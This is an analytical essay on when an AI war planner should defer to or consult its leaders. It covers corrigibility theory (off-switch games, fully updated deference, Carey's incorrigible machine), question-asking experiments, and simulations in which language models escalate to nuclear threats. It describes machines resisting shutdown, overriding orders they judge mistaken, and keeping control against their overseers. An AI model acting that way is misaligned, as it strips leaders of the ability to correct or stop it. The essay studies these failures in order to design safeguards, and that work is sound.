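*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an online essay on assistance games (CIRL is an older name for them), describes a milder version. In its example, a robot and a human play 100 rounds, and the human can reply to a proposal only by allowing it or switching the robot off. If she tries to switch it off in the first round, the robot does better by staying on, doing nothing that round and proposing something else in the next. A third reply, "wait", removes the problem because she can then refuse one action without ending the game, and the robot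 has no reason to resist if she still chooses to switch it off.

In that essay's examples, a robot that fails to shut down usually pauses or gathers information and seldom carries out the action that the human refused. This is only partly reassuring, because a planner that stays in control of a campaign against its leaders' wishes is already doing something they tried to stop.

### The reply from assistance games

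Defenders of assistance games can accept that deference fades and argue that it should. Suppose a planner faces a hundred separate choices like the one in the fleet example and is right to be 99% sure each time. Asking every time would use 200 points of attention to prevent, on average, one unwanted strike worth −100, so the planner does better by acting without asking.

Stuart Russell made a stronger version of this reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose institute had put forward the argument about fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records the exchange. Russell said the argument describes a machine that is certain of a very bad aim, which could happen only if its designers had given every other aim a probability of zero at the start.

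Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning once the drawbacks of getting more information outweigh the benefits, even if it is still uncertain. He expected that any learning rule people know how to write down would by then have settled on something far from what they want.

Russell also questioned the option of a machine avoiding correction while it continues to watch. Under the off-switch theorem, the machine should ask before doing this too, unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. A war planner has no such guarantee, because leaders who want to take back control of a campaign may have only minutes to change its course, and a planner that keeps control uses up those minutes. If the leaders correctly judge whether letting the planner continue serves their aim, it can only gain by asking them. It would prefer to keep control without asking only if it expected them to refuse wrongly.

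The two sides disagree about that expectation. A planner with a false picture of its leaders will see correct refusals as mistakes. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. Russell's replies succeed if it can't, and Yudkowsky's succeed if it can.

### An aim that nobody put on the list

Misspecification, an error in the planner's model of leaders, can make the planner wrong in a way that cannot be corrected. In the simplest case, the planner never considers an aim that leaders might have. That aim starts with a probability of zero, and under the rules of probability no evidence can raise it.

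Suppose the leaders' real aim is to reassure an ally whose coast the fleet protects, but the planner considers only the two usual aims, protecting the fleet and avoiding a wider war. If the leaders' remarks keep fitting the first aim better than the second, the planner will become almost certain of the first. No remark can lead it to the real aim, because it gave that aim a starting probability of zero. If it had started at 1%, and each remark were one and a half times as likely from leaders with that aim as from leaders who put the fleet first, reassuring the ally would become the most probable aim after eleven remarks.

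Leaving an aim off the planner's list also affects whether it obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its estimate of a human's preferences will carry out an order only if the ordered action is best under at least one of the preferences it considers. In the fleet example, both kinds of leader preferred withdrawing the ships to holding position when withdrawal was also an option. If leaders order the fleet to hold position, neither aim on the planner's list can explain the order. The planner will treat it as a mistake and withdraw the ships in view of the ally.

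Milli and colleagues tested this by giving simulated robots too few or too many features to model what a human wanted. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse for the human than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a robot with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed and eventually achieved the full gain over it. So if designers are unsure whether leaders care about something, they should include it in the planner's model.

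Russell replied to worries about omissions that a near miss may be good enough. If a machine's aim differs from the true one by 0.1% and people get 99.9% of what they could have had, they are probably still far better off than without the machine. This argument works for errors of degree. If leaders value the fleet's safety at 60 and the planner estimates 58, it will make almost all the same choices. But leaders also refuse to risk some things, such as an ally's trust, and if the planner leaves one of those out, the option it ranks best can be the worst. Astral Codex Ten adds that even a small difference in aims gives the machine a reason to resist shutdown, although its resistance could then do little harm.

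### Carey's faulty machine

A machine can also err in how it scores an aim it does consider. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, analyses a machine that chooses between a safe action, worth +1 to the human, and a gamble, worth +2 to half of all humans and −50 to the other half. The human knows which half she belongs to and can tell the machine what to do.

In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign. The faulty machine calculates that the gamble is worth +54 to the people it would actually harm and +2 to everyone else, so it chooses the gamble whatever the human says. It harms her in 5% of games, which lowers her average score across all games by 2.5 points. The other 95% can yield at most 2 points each, which adds at most 1.9 points to that average, so no strategy gives her a positive average score.

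Adding an off-switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects the gamble to turn out better than being switched off, whichever of the two kinds of human it serves. It starts out completely unsure which kind she is, as it should in an assistance game. It could learn a good deal about her from her instruction, but nothing that would change its choice. A planner can likewise be unsure about its leaders in many ways and still be certain that nothing they say would change its decision.

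The off-switch theorem does not cover this machine because it assumes that the machine's beliefs are correct. Carey argues that designers would have to make a machine uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He also points out that an off-switch exists for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on those safeguards.

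Carey then tries several patches. Hard-wiring the machine to shut down when told works, and the human can average 0.9 points per game. But a faulty machine will still take the gamble if it can reach it by a route where she has no chance to give the instruction. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes it stop even when it is working properly. Giving it the same reward whether or not it shuts down is fragile, because the machine will avoid the switch for even a trivial gain. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separately verified part of the system that still works when the rest is wrong and that the machine has no incentive to avoid.

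The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, supported Carey's research. Carey's examples show how a single error can make a system stop deferring, but he assumed the 10% error rate, which doesn't measure how common such errors are.

Milli and colleagues had already proposed a way to detect a bad model. Their robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it checks whether its model would have led it to obey if that order had been the first it received. If it would not have obeyed almost all of them, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the test when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

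Carey gives a case where the test fails. A machine treats two different actions as one, and whenever it chooses that action it performs the worse version. It predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial, so it passes the test and then keeps doing the wrong thing indefinitely. A planner whose software stored "hold fire" and "hold fire and withdraw" as the same order could pass in this way.

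Designers would probably run such a test on a war planner in exercises and minor operations, where some of the leaders' concerns never come up. Ten orders about patrol routes are unlikely to show what leaders would refuse to risk in a nuclear crisis.

### Aims that change

Milli and colleagues, like Carey, model the human's preferences as fixed. But leaders' preferences can change within hours, after a casualty report, an election result or a call from an ally.

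Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that leaders who put the fleet first come to care more about avoiding a wider war, and the same chance of a change the other way. If the planner hears nothing new, its confidence after n hours should be:

p(n) = 50% + (p(0) − 50%) × 0.96ⁿ

| Hours since the planner was 99% sure | Warranted confidence | Value of an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
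| 1 | 97% | 3 |
| 6 | 88% | 12 |
| 24 | 68% | 32 |

When the penalty for asking is 2, the planner should start asking again after about half an hour. After 34 hours of silence, its confidence has fallen below 62.5%, and it should hold unless leaders tell it otherwise. A planner that assumes leaders' aims are fixed would stay 99% confident and would strike the next day based on what leaders wanted the day before.

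The 2% rate is invented, and nobody could estimate it well for a particular government. But at any rate above zero, confidence decays between observations, so a planner can't learn its leaders' aims just once. This slightly weakens the argument about fully updated deference, since a machine that keeps control in order to learn the aim must keep checking whether the aim has changed. The argument still has force because the machine could check by watching leaders without obeying them.

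Leaders' aims can change, which also affects when the planner should ask. Suppose the planner is 70% sure now and could strike in six hours. An answer it gets now will be partly out of date by then and adds about 25 points, while an answer just before the strike adds about 34. Waiting is better only if the planner is likely to reach leaders at the last moment. If it would strike without a reply, the chance of a timely reply has to be above about 72%. Otherwise it should ask now.

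### Repairing the planner's beliefs

The simulations with surplus features suggest that the most direct fix is to widen the set of aims the planner considers. Designers can't list everything that leaders might care about, but they can add an entry for "something else". Suppose the planner gives this entry a 3% probability and scores a strike at −200 if it is true. It divides the other 97% between the two usual aims, putting 99% of that share on the fleet. An answer is then worth about 7 points instead of 1, so asking is justified even though the planner loses 2 points by asking.

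But someone has to choose the −200 for an aim that nobody has described. The 3% may also shrink. Specific aims usually predict the leaders' behaviour more sharply than "something else" does, so ordinary updating tends to shift probability towards whichever listed aim fits best.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values can't be measured on a common scale. If he was right, there may be no single scoring of outcomes for the planner to discover. The paper distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether she has one. Adding more possible utility functions to a planner's list addresses only the first kind.

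Designers could instead set a minimum level of uncertainty for the planner. If they cap its confidence at 95%, an answer is always worth at least 5 by its own estimate, and it will ask whenever the loss from asking is smaller than that. When the evidence supports 99% confidence, each such question loses 2 and gains 1. That loss may be reasonable for a few decisions about war and peace, but asking about thousands of routine choices would fill the leaders' queue.

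Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured a similar loss in a version of their game where the robot gets a noisy signal of what a customer wants. Making the robot less sure than its evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but, past a certain point, reduced the value it produced. Value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. The more actions the robot had to choose from, the more value it lost for the same gain in deference, which is a bad sign for planning systems that generate hundreds of options for each problem.

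A fixed cap on the planner's confidence also fails when leaders are busiest. If the penalty for asking is 8, a planner capped at 95% still strikes without asking. To make it ask, designers would have to cap its confidence below 92%, and it would then interrupt leaders more than necessary in quieter hours.

Any such belief may be hard to install. Yudkowsky argued in his exchange with Russell that nobody knew how to give deep-learning systems a precise goal about the outside world. Russell replied that future AI might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly. Such a planner could use a language model to read reports and a separate calculation, which people can inspect, to decide when to ask. The cap would then be easy to write, though it would still depend on how well the language model estimated the leaders' aims.

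### Preferences with gaps

Benavoli and colleagues propose changing how the machine represents preferences. Standard models assume that a person can always say which of two options she prefers, or that she values them equally. But leaders may be unable to weigh a danger to 3,000 sailors against a one-in-ten risk of a wider war. If a planner forces them to choose, they may pick one option on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

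A planner that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversal as an error, so it will rate leaders as less reliable and defer to them less, although they have made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare makes them look irrational to the machine. They recommend letting people decline to choose, and having the machine learn several scores for each option instead of one. In one of their examples, one option scores 9.5 and 3.1 on two measures, and another scores 9.1 and 8.9. Both remain acceptable because each is better on one measure. A third option, which scores 7.3 and 1.8, loses to the first because it is worse on both.

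This could help with fully updated deference, because the gap is in the leaders' preferences themselves. A planner could learn everything about what they want and still find no best option. But the model doesn't require it to take such cases to leaders. If striking and withdrawing are both acceptable, a planner short of time could pick either one without being irrational. It also needs an instruction to ask when the options are incomparable, and a fallback action in case nobody replies.

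Other proposals change the planner's objectives rather than its beliefs. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate objective that ranks above the task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues similarly give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over other goals. A planner built this way would obey leaders whether or not it was confident, but designers would still have to decide which choices it must bring to them.

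### When leaders know facts that the planner lacks

A planner that knows its leaders' aims perfectly may still need to ask them about facts. The file-deleting assistant that Garber and colleagues describe was certain of its user's preferences, but it still gained by asking her before running modern code.

Suppose the planner in the fleet example is certain that leaders put the fleet first, but sees a 10% chance that they have secretly agreed terms under which the enemy will stand the launchers down tonight. A strike would then wreck the agreement and put the fleet in more danger, an outcome valued at −100. Striking unasked is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. The answer adds 10 points, which justifies asking even in the busy hour, when a question subtracts 8.

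In this case, the planner doesn't need to ask "Do you still put the fleet first?" because it already knows the answer. It should ask whether leaders know of any reason to wait. But if its model doesn't allow for secret talks or agreements between leaders and the enemy, it will assign no value to that question and strike without asking.

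## Whether current AI models ask when they should

The planner in these calculations weighs the benefit of each question against the trouble of asking it. Existing AI models may not do this, and only experiments can show when they consult people. The most direct experiment would place an AI planner in a simulated crisis, give its leaders an aim that the planner had to discover, and let it choose between consulting them and acting. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

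In most crisis simulations, a language model plays the government. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wargame in which five models responded to one another over a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 preset options ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends this method from escalation to legal and moral risks. A model that plays the government has no leaders above it, so simulations like these can show how it uses force but not whether it would consult anyone first.

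The evidence on asking comes from trivia, cooking and board games, where a model can put questions to someone and little is at stake.

### A procedure for deciding when to ask

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built REVOIR, a procedure that compares asking with acting before every reply. It treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the user's intent is hidden. REVOIR works by prompting an ordinary language model several times, so it needs no extra training.

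Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, without saying whether they mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. REVOIR then goes through these steps:

1. The model writes down five guesses at what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total turns the scores into a belief.
2. It drafts five possible questions. For each one, it simulates the reply that a user with each intent would give, revises its belief, and writes the answer it would then offer.
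3. It scores those answers against the guessed intents, and subtracts a penalty if the question or the reply runs over a word limit.
4. It scores the answer it could give at once, and asks a question only if the best question comes out ahead.

In a simplified version with only the two films, suppose the model puts 60% on the 1947 one, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Answering at once is worth 0.6, and asking is worth 1 minus the penalty, so the model asks if the penalty is below 0.4. The fleet planner compares asking with striking in the same way. (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the whole expected score after the reply, not for the improvement over acting now. The decision is the same either way.)

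If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering also produces information, so REVOIR adds the expected value of a second attempt to the value of acting. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the highest word limit, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final and 2.6 when users could correct it. A war planner could use this reasoning for a draft plan, which leaders can send back, but a missile strike is closer to the version in which the first answer is final.

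### What the procedure achieved

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. Another language model played the users and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B when the first answer was final:

| Method | Questions per conversation | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Reason step by step, free to ask | 3.8 | 0.541 |
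| Ask until uncertainty falls below a set level | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Choose questions by how informative they are | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, tight word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, generous word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Majority vote over 20 step-by-step attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| See the right answer and rephrase it | 0 | 0.619 |

The model that chose the most informative questions asked nine per conversation and still did worse than REVOIR, which asked six. It kept asking as long as the replies reduced its uncertainty, even when they no longer improved the answer.

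The gains are modest, though. At its best, REVOIR closed a little under half the gap between the score for answering at once and the score of a model that had seen the right answer. The majority vote scored slightly higher than REVOIR but processed more than three times as much text. With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR beat every version of step-by-step reasoning when the first answer was final.

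The second test was closer to learning someone's aims. An assistant prepared meals in a text simulation with more than 230 objects, for simulated users with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose tastes were among the examples in its prompt, and 56% for new users. A policy that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

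Part of that lead came from the examples. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. Records of earlier crises might help a war planner in the same way, if its present leaders resemble the leaders in those records. Even with the examples, REVOIR failed to satisfy more than four in ten of the new users' preferences.

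REVOIR looks only one step ahead, assuming that it will act as soon as it has a reply, so it can fail to ask two questions that are worth asking only together. Unlike a planner with a fixed list of aims, it lets the model propose new guesses about the user's intent after each reply. This is an advantage because the model can add an aim that nobody thought of at the start, provided it has not already stopped asking.

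The users were also simulated. People reviewed 89 of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user in 72 of them about whether the last answer was satisfactory. But the simulated user had accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people found unsatisfactory, so real users would probably have continued some conversations that the simulation ended.

In another test, the simulated users gave a dismissive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess," 20% of the time. REVOIR still scored highest with both Llama models when the first answer was final. This is mildly encouraging for a planner whose leaders are distracted. But those replies were unhelpful rather than false, and a tired leader does more harm by naming the wrong aim than by giving a dismissive answer.

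### More reasoning, fewer questions

Many current models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five effort levels, with a standard prompting method that lets the model decide whether to ask questions. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions. Its answers improved only a little, and not steadily, as effort rose. Other reasoning models showed similar trends.

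The extra reasoning doesn't seem to have resolved the ambiguity, which would have justified asking less. The model couldn't work out users' intentions from the text, and REVOIR got better answers from the same model by asking more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models spent the extra reasoning on composing a better answer rather than on considering whether a question would help.

A government would presumably run an AI war planner at high effort. If the pattern holds for planning, the planner would then write a longer and more polished argument for a strike but be less likely to check what the strike was for. The evidence so far comes from small, cheap models answering trivia questions, so larger models could behave differently.

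Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite handled ambiguous questions without asking, by answering several interpretations at once. When asked about Santa, for example, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. With some reasoning turned on, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the grader did not deduct points for covering interpretations the user hadn't meant. Covering every interpretation works for trivia, but a war planner can't both strike the launchers and leave them alone. It can sometimes find a compromise, such as withdrawing the fleet.

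### Asking in a game of Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. A Captain tries to sink hidden ships on an 8×8 grid. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a Spotter, who sees the whole board. The Captain has at most 40 shots and 15 questions per game.

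The 42 human players and GPT-5 each asked about 8 questions a game. Two weaker models, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, asked 14 or 15. Llama-4-Scout tended to use up its whole allowance of questions at the start, and 18.5% of its questions could not have given it any new information. These two models erred by asking too much, the opposite of the reasoning models that stopped asking. Neither result supports a general claim that AI asks too much or too little.

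The number of questions a Captain asks is a poor measure of judgement in this game, because questions used up no shots and asking all 15 didn't lower the score. GPT-5 got more out of each answer, but the game can't show whether it would hold back a question to save a busy person's time.

Grand and colleagues then gave the weaker models a calculation for choosing questions, another for choosing shots, and a rule for deciding between the two. The rule has the Captain ask only if

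0.95 × (chance of a hit on the next shot, after an answer) > (chance of a hit now)

The 0.95 is a small discount for waiting. With all three additions, Llama-4-Scout's score for accurate shooting rose from 0.37 to 0.76. GPT-5 scored 0.72 without them, and Llama-4-Scout cost about 1% as much to run.

Better questions alone added only 0.02 to 0.03 to the weaker models' scores. The models asked good questions but then seemed not to use the answers fully when choosing where to fire. Choosing shots by calculation improved scores more reliably. A war planner could fail in the same way if it asked leaders the right question but changed its plan too little in response to the answer, and an audit that only counted consultations would miss this.

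The game also gives a rough estimate of how often people get an easy question wrong. Human Spotters, who could see the board and only had to answer yes or no, were right 92.5% of the time. For a planner that is 95% confident about the fleet, following leaders with a 7.5% error rate is worth only about 0.35 points more than striking without asking, which is less than the 2 points of attention that asking uses. Leaders in a crisis would surely try harder than people playing a board game, but there is no strong reason to expect them to be more accurate.

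All the questions in Battleship are about facts. The Captain and the Spotter both want to sink the ships, so the Captain never has to find out what anybody wants.

### Nuclear crises with nobody to ask

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed recent simulation of AI models in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

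On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It picked actions from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the steps, but Payne gave each step a number for his analysis, with 1,000 for full nuclear war. The briefing for one of the two leaders described him as valuing consultation with his advisers, but the model had no way to consult anyone during a turn.

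Nine games had no stated deadline, apart from a 40-turn maximum, and 12 had one written into the scenario. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Share of games in which it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |

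On the simulation's escalation scale, 175 is nuclear posturing, 850 is a threat of strategic nuclear strikes, 950 is a final warning, and 1,000 is full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation replaced its choices of 950 and 725 with a more extreme action. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full nuclear war. In one of GPT-5.2's two cases, the model had described its attack as "strictly limited to military targets". A planner that asked leaders to approve a strike in those words would be telling them what it intended but not what could go wrong.

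The effect of the deadline is less certain than it looks in the table. Payne notes that he can't fully separate it from the effects of the rest of the scenario, because he did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The deadline games included a threat to the survival of the leader's regime and fear of a first strike, and either alone might make a player more aggressive. There were also few games, since 17% is probably one game in six. Claude changed much less, and the median of its highest actions was around 850 in both groups.

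Payne suggests that OpenAI's training of GPT-5.2 on human ratings gave it a preference for restraint that time pressure could overcome, though he can't check this from outside the company. Another explanation is that the model had to guess its goal. Payne assumed that players would seek the security of their state, with territory as a stand-in, but acknowledges that the code doesn't make this explicit. A player who thinks the goal is to avoid nuclear war will accept losing ground, while one who thinks it is to avoid losing will take enormous risks on the last turn. A deadline may have changed which reading seemed right, and a planner with leaders above it could have asked them which goal they intended.

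Deadlines make it less likely that political leaders will answer in time. If deadlines also make a model choose more extreme actions, the planner has to rely on its own judgement in the situations where that judgement has changed most. Designers would have to test a fallback action under deadlines, because good behaviour in an unhurried exercise could be misleading.

None of the three models ever chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line. A planner with the same habit might never present a concession to leaders as an option, and they could then choose only among the options it had listed.

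### Signalling, threats and use

Payne's results are easy to misread because several similar figures measure different things. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first reports that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, then gives the same figure for nuclear signalling, which covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations without any use of weapons. In Payne's results, both sides signalled in 95% of games (20 of 21), and at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in the same proportion.

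The article also says that GPT-5.2 made tactical strikes in 79% of its games, but the correct figure is 64%, and 79% is Gemini's. It uses a figure of 76% to illustrate dropping bombs, but in Payne's results that is the share of games that reached threats of strategic strikes.

Payne's figures for tactical use may be too high. They appear to count every action numbered 450 or above, including a threat at 850 and a warning at 950. In one game, Claude chose the threat because it would stay "below actual nuclear use". Some of the games in the 95% may therefore have involved severe threats but no nuclear explosion. The models still escalated a long way, but a planner that threatens a strike instead of launching one leaves its leaders time to intervene.

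### Confidence and accuracy

A planner that decides when to ask from its own confidence needs good calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. REVOIR, for example, bases its belief on a language model's scores out of ten for its own guesses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues preferred these scores to the model's internal probabilities, which can shift with typos or the length of a text. But the scores only rank the guesses by how plausible they seem. Nothing in the procedure ensures that a guess with a weight of 70% is right 70% of the time.

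REVOIR also uses these weights to estimate how likely a user is to correct it. To save computation, it sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the weight of its top guess. If that weight is 95%, the estimate is 5%, however often users have actually corrected it. An overconfident model would undervalue questions and also underestimate how often people would object to its actions.

In Payne's games without deadlines, the models' forecasts of their opponents' actions were off by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. GPT-5.2's forecasts were 43 points too low on average, so it tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed.

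The worst errors came when an opponent with a long record changed its behaviour. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic strikes and won. Claude was predicting an enemy, but a planner would learn its own leaders' aims by similar reasoning. It can become very sure of how they will choose in a crisis after seeing them make only routine decisions.

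A model can also express doubt without acting on it. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but raised its action to 850 in the same turn. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could estimate its uncertainty but that this had not improved its forecasts. The models had nobody to consult, so they had fewer ways to act on such doubts than a planner would have. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that a model that writes about its limits will also ask for help. A safer design would feed the stated doubt into a separate rule that decides when to ask.

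### The same prompt a hundred times

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to play a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how definitely it would order an invasion or other intervention. He wrote five scenarios and varied seven conditions in each, such as the chance of victory and the expected deaths. He ran each of the resulting 640 versions 100 times.

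The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Expected deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points.

Scores had a standard deviation of about 22 points, but this overstates how erratic the model was, because it mixes differences between the versions with differences between repeated runs. Each of the two strongest conditions was present in half of the versions, so the variance it explains is its effect squared and divided by four. Together they account for about 62% of the total:

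(25.6² / 4 + 22.9² / 4) / 21.8² ≈ 0.62

Repeated runs can therefore account for at most the other 38%, or a standard deviation of about 13 points. The true figure is probably lower, because the other conditions also explain some of the variation.

Even a smaller spread could determine whether a planner consults leaders. In the busy hour when a question loses 8 points, the planner asks leaders whenever its confidence is below 92%. Suppose the evidence supports 90%, and the planner's estimate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. About a third of the time, it would strike without asking, on identical evidence. The average loss is small, because asking and striking are almost equally good at that point. But leaders couldn't predict whether they would be consulted, and an inquiry that reran the planner afterwards might get a different answer.

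Running the planner several times and asking leaders whenever the runs disagree would help with random variation, but not with an error that every run shares.

Scores varied much more between models than between runs of the same model, with averages ranging from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A ministry that replaced the model in its planner could change how readily the system uses force, even if the instructions stayed the same.

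Chupilkin also varied whether the opportunity to act was about to close. In most scenarios this made no significant difference to GPT-4o-mini's answers, though it affected GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 more. This contrasts with GPT-5.2's behaviour under Payne's deadlines, but Chupilkin's models were older and the tasks were quite different. A closing opportunity in a single question may affect a model less than the last turn of a game it is losing. The effect of time pressure probably has to be measured for each model and each kind of task.

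### Applying this to war planning

REVOIR's method applies to war planning better than its results do. A war planner could list possible aims, simulate what leaders with each aim would reply, and compare asking with acting. It would need a different penalty for asking, because REVOIR penalizes long messages and assumes that the reply will arrive. When there is little time to decide, the planner would also have to estimate the chance of a reply in time and the value of its fallback action.

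The scoring would be harder to replace. Researchers can check a trivia answer against a reference, and a simulated cook's work against a list of preferences. They have no reference for how leaders would judge a strike that widened a war, so a language model's score for that outcome would be another guess. If the score were badly wrong, the comparison between asking and acting would be wrong too, however carefully the planner made it.

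Asking also helps only if the system accepts the answer. Trivia and cooking tests provide little evidence of whether it would, because the assistant has no reason to resist an answer such as a preference for non-dairy milk.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing tools. They could take a crisis like Payne's, assign the leaders a hidden aim, and let the planner consult them at any turn. Some replies would come late, and some would be wrong. Researchers would run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and at low and high reasoning effort, to measure each effect separately. Because they would know the hidden aim and the chance of a reply, they could calculate when the planner should have asked.

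The experiment would need far more than 21 games. If a planner wrongly struck without asking in one crisis out of a hundred, the chance of seeing it happen even once in 21 games would be only 19%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 games.

Real crises are much too rare for this kind of testing. Suppose a planner reports 95% confidence about its leaders' aim in each of ten crises, but is right only 80% of the time on average. It has a 38% chance of being right in at least nine, and its record would then roughly match its stated confidence.

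## Deciding in advance what must be asked

Crises are too rare to show whether a planner's confidence is justified, so a government may not want the planner to decide when to ask based on that confidence. Leaders can settle some of this before a crisis by answering foreseeable questions, setting thresholds at which the planner must ask, reserving some decisions for themselves however sure the planner is, and choosing a fallback action for each case in which they might not reply. Armed forces already do most of this with human commanders.

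### Answers collected beforehand

Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how forces may use force, largely answer commanders' questions in advance. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, explains that these rules carry guidance from the president and the defence secretary to deployed units. One purpose is to keep commanders' actions in line with national policy when they may be unable to reach higher authority.

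A war planner could store more specific answers. In a calm week, officials might ask leaders whether they would accept a strike that risked a wider war in the fleet example, and record what they said. The planner would then have an answer at once in the crisis.

The stored answer needs an expiry date because leaders' aims change. Suppose again that leaders have a 2% chance each hour of switching from one aim to the other, and that the stored answer was right when they gave it.

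| Circumstances | How long "strike" stays usable | How long "hold" stays usable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking again loses 2 points | 1 hour | 1.7 hours |
| Asking again loses 8 points | 4.3 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Nobody can reach the leaders | 34 hours | No limit |

Approval to strike should expire sooner than an instruction to hold, because acting on outdated approval risks a loss of 100, while following an outdated instruction to hold only forgoes a gain of 60. When approval expires, the planner should hold. Leaders' aims presumably change more slowly in peacetime, so their answers stay valid for longer, but an expiry date that suits a calm month will be too late once a crisis starts.

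Events can make an approval obsolete before its expiry date. US policy lets some weapons attack a "specific target group" that a person has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may find and attack them individually. The person who approved the attack could have specified that the approval would end if the formation broke up.

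Existing rules often have no expiry date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), the baseline for US forces worldwide, stay in effect until someone rescinds them. Human commanders may notice that an old rule no longer fits the political situation, but a planner that treats every stored answer as current would not.

People may also misjudge what they would want in a crisis they have only imagined. Suppose leaders state their aim wrongly 20% of the time in calm discussion and 5% in the real crisis. For a planner that is 70% confident, following the advance answer is worth 27.6. If waiting forfeits the strike, asking during the crisis is worth 38.4q − 2, where q is the chance of a reply in time. Asking then is better only if q is above 77%, so even poor advance answers can be useful when leaders are hard to reach.

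Answers that leaders give in advance don't help with questions nobody foresaw, such as what to do if secret talks are under way. Keeping a written record of the answers is also dangerous, because an enemy who stole it would learn what the leaders refuse to risk.

### Thresholds that trigger a question

Military staffs already use lists of triggers, which US doctrine calls commander's critical information requirements, to decide when to interrupt a commander. The commander names in advance the few facts about the enemy, the surroundings and friendly forces that would affect decisions he expects to make, and the staff reports any of them as soon as it learns of it. For the fleet, the list might include the enemy fuelling its launchers or an ally closing its ports.

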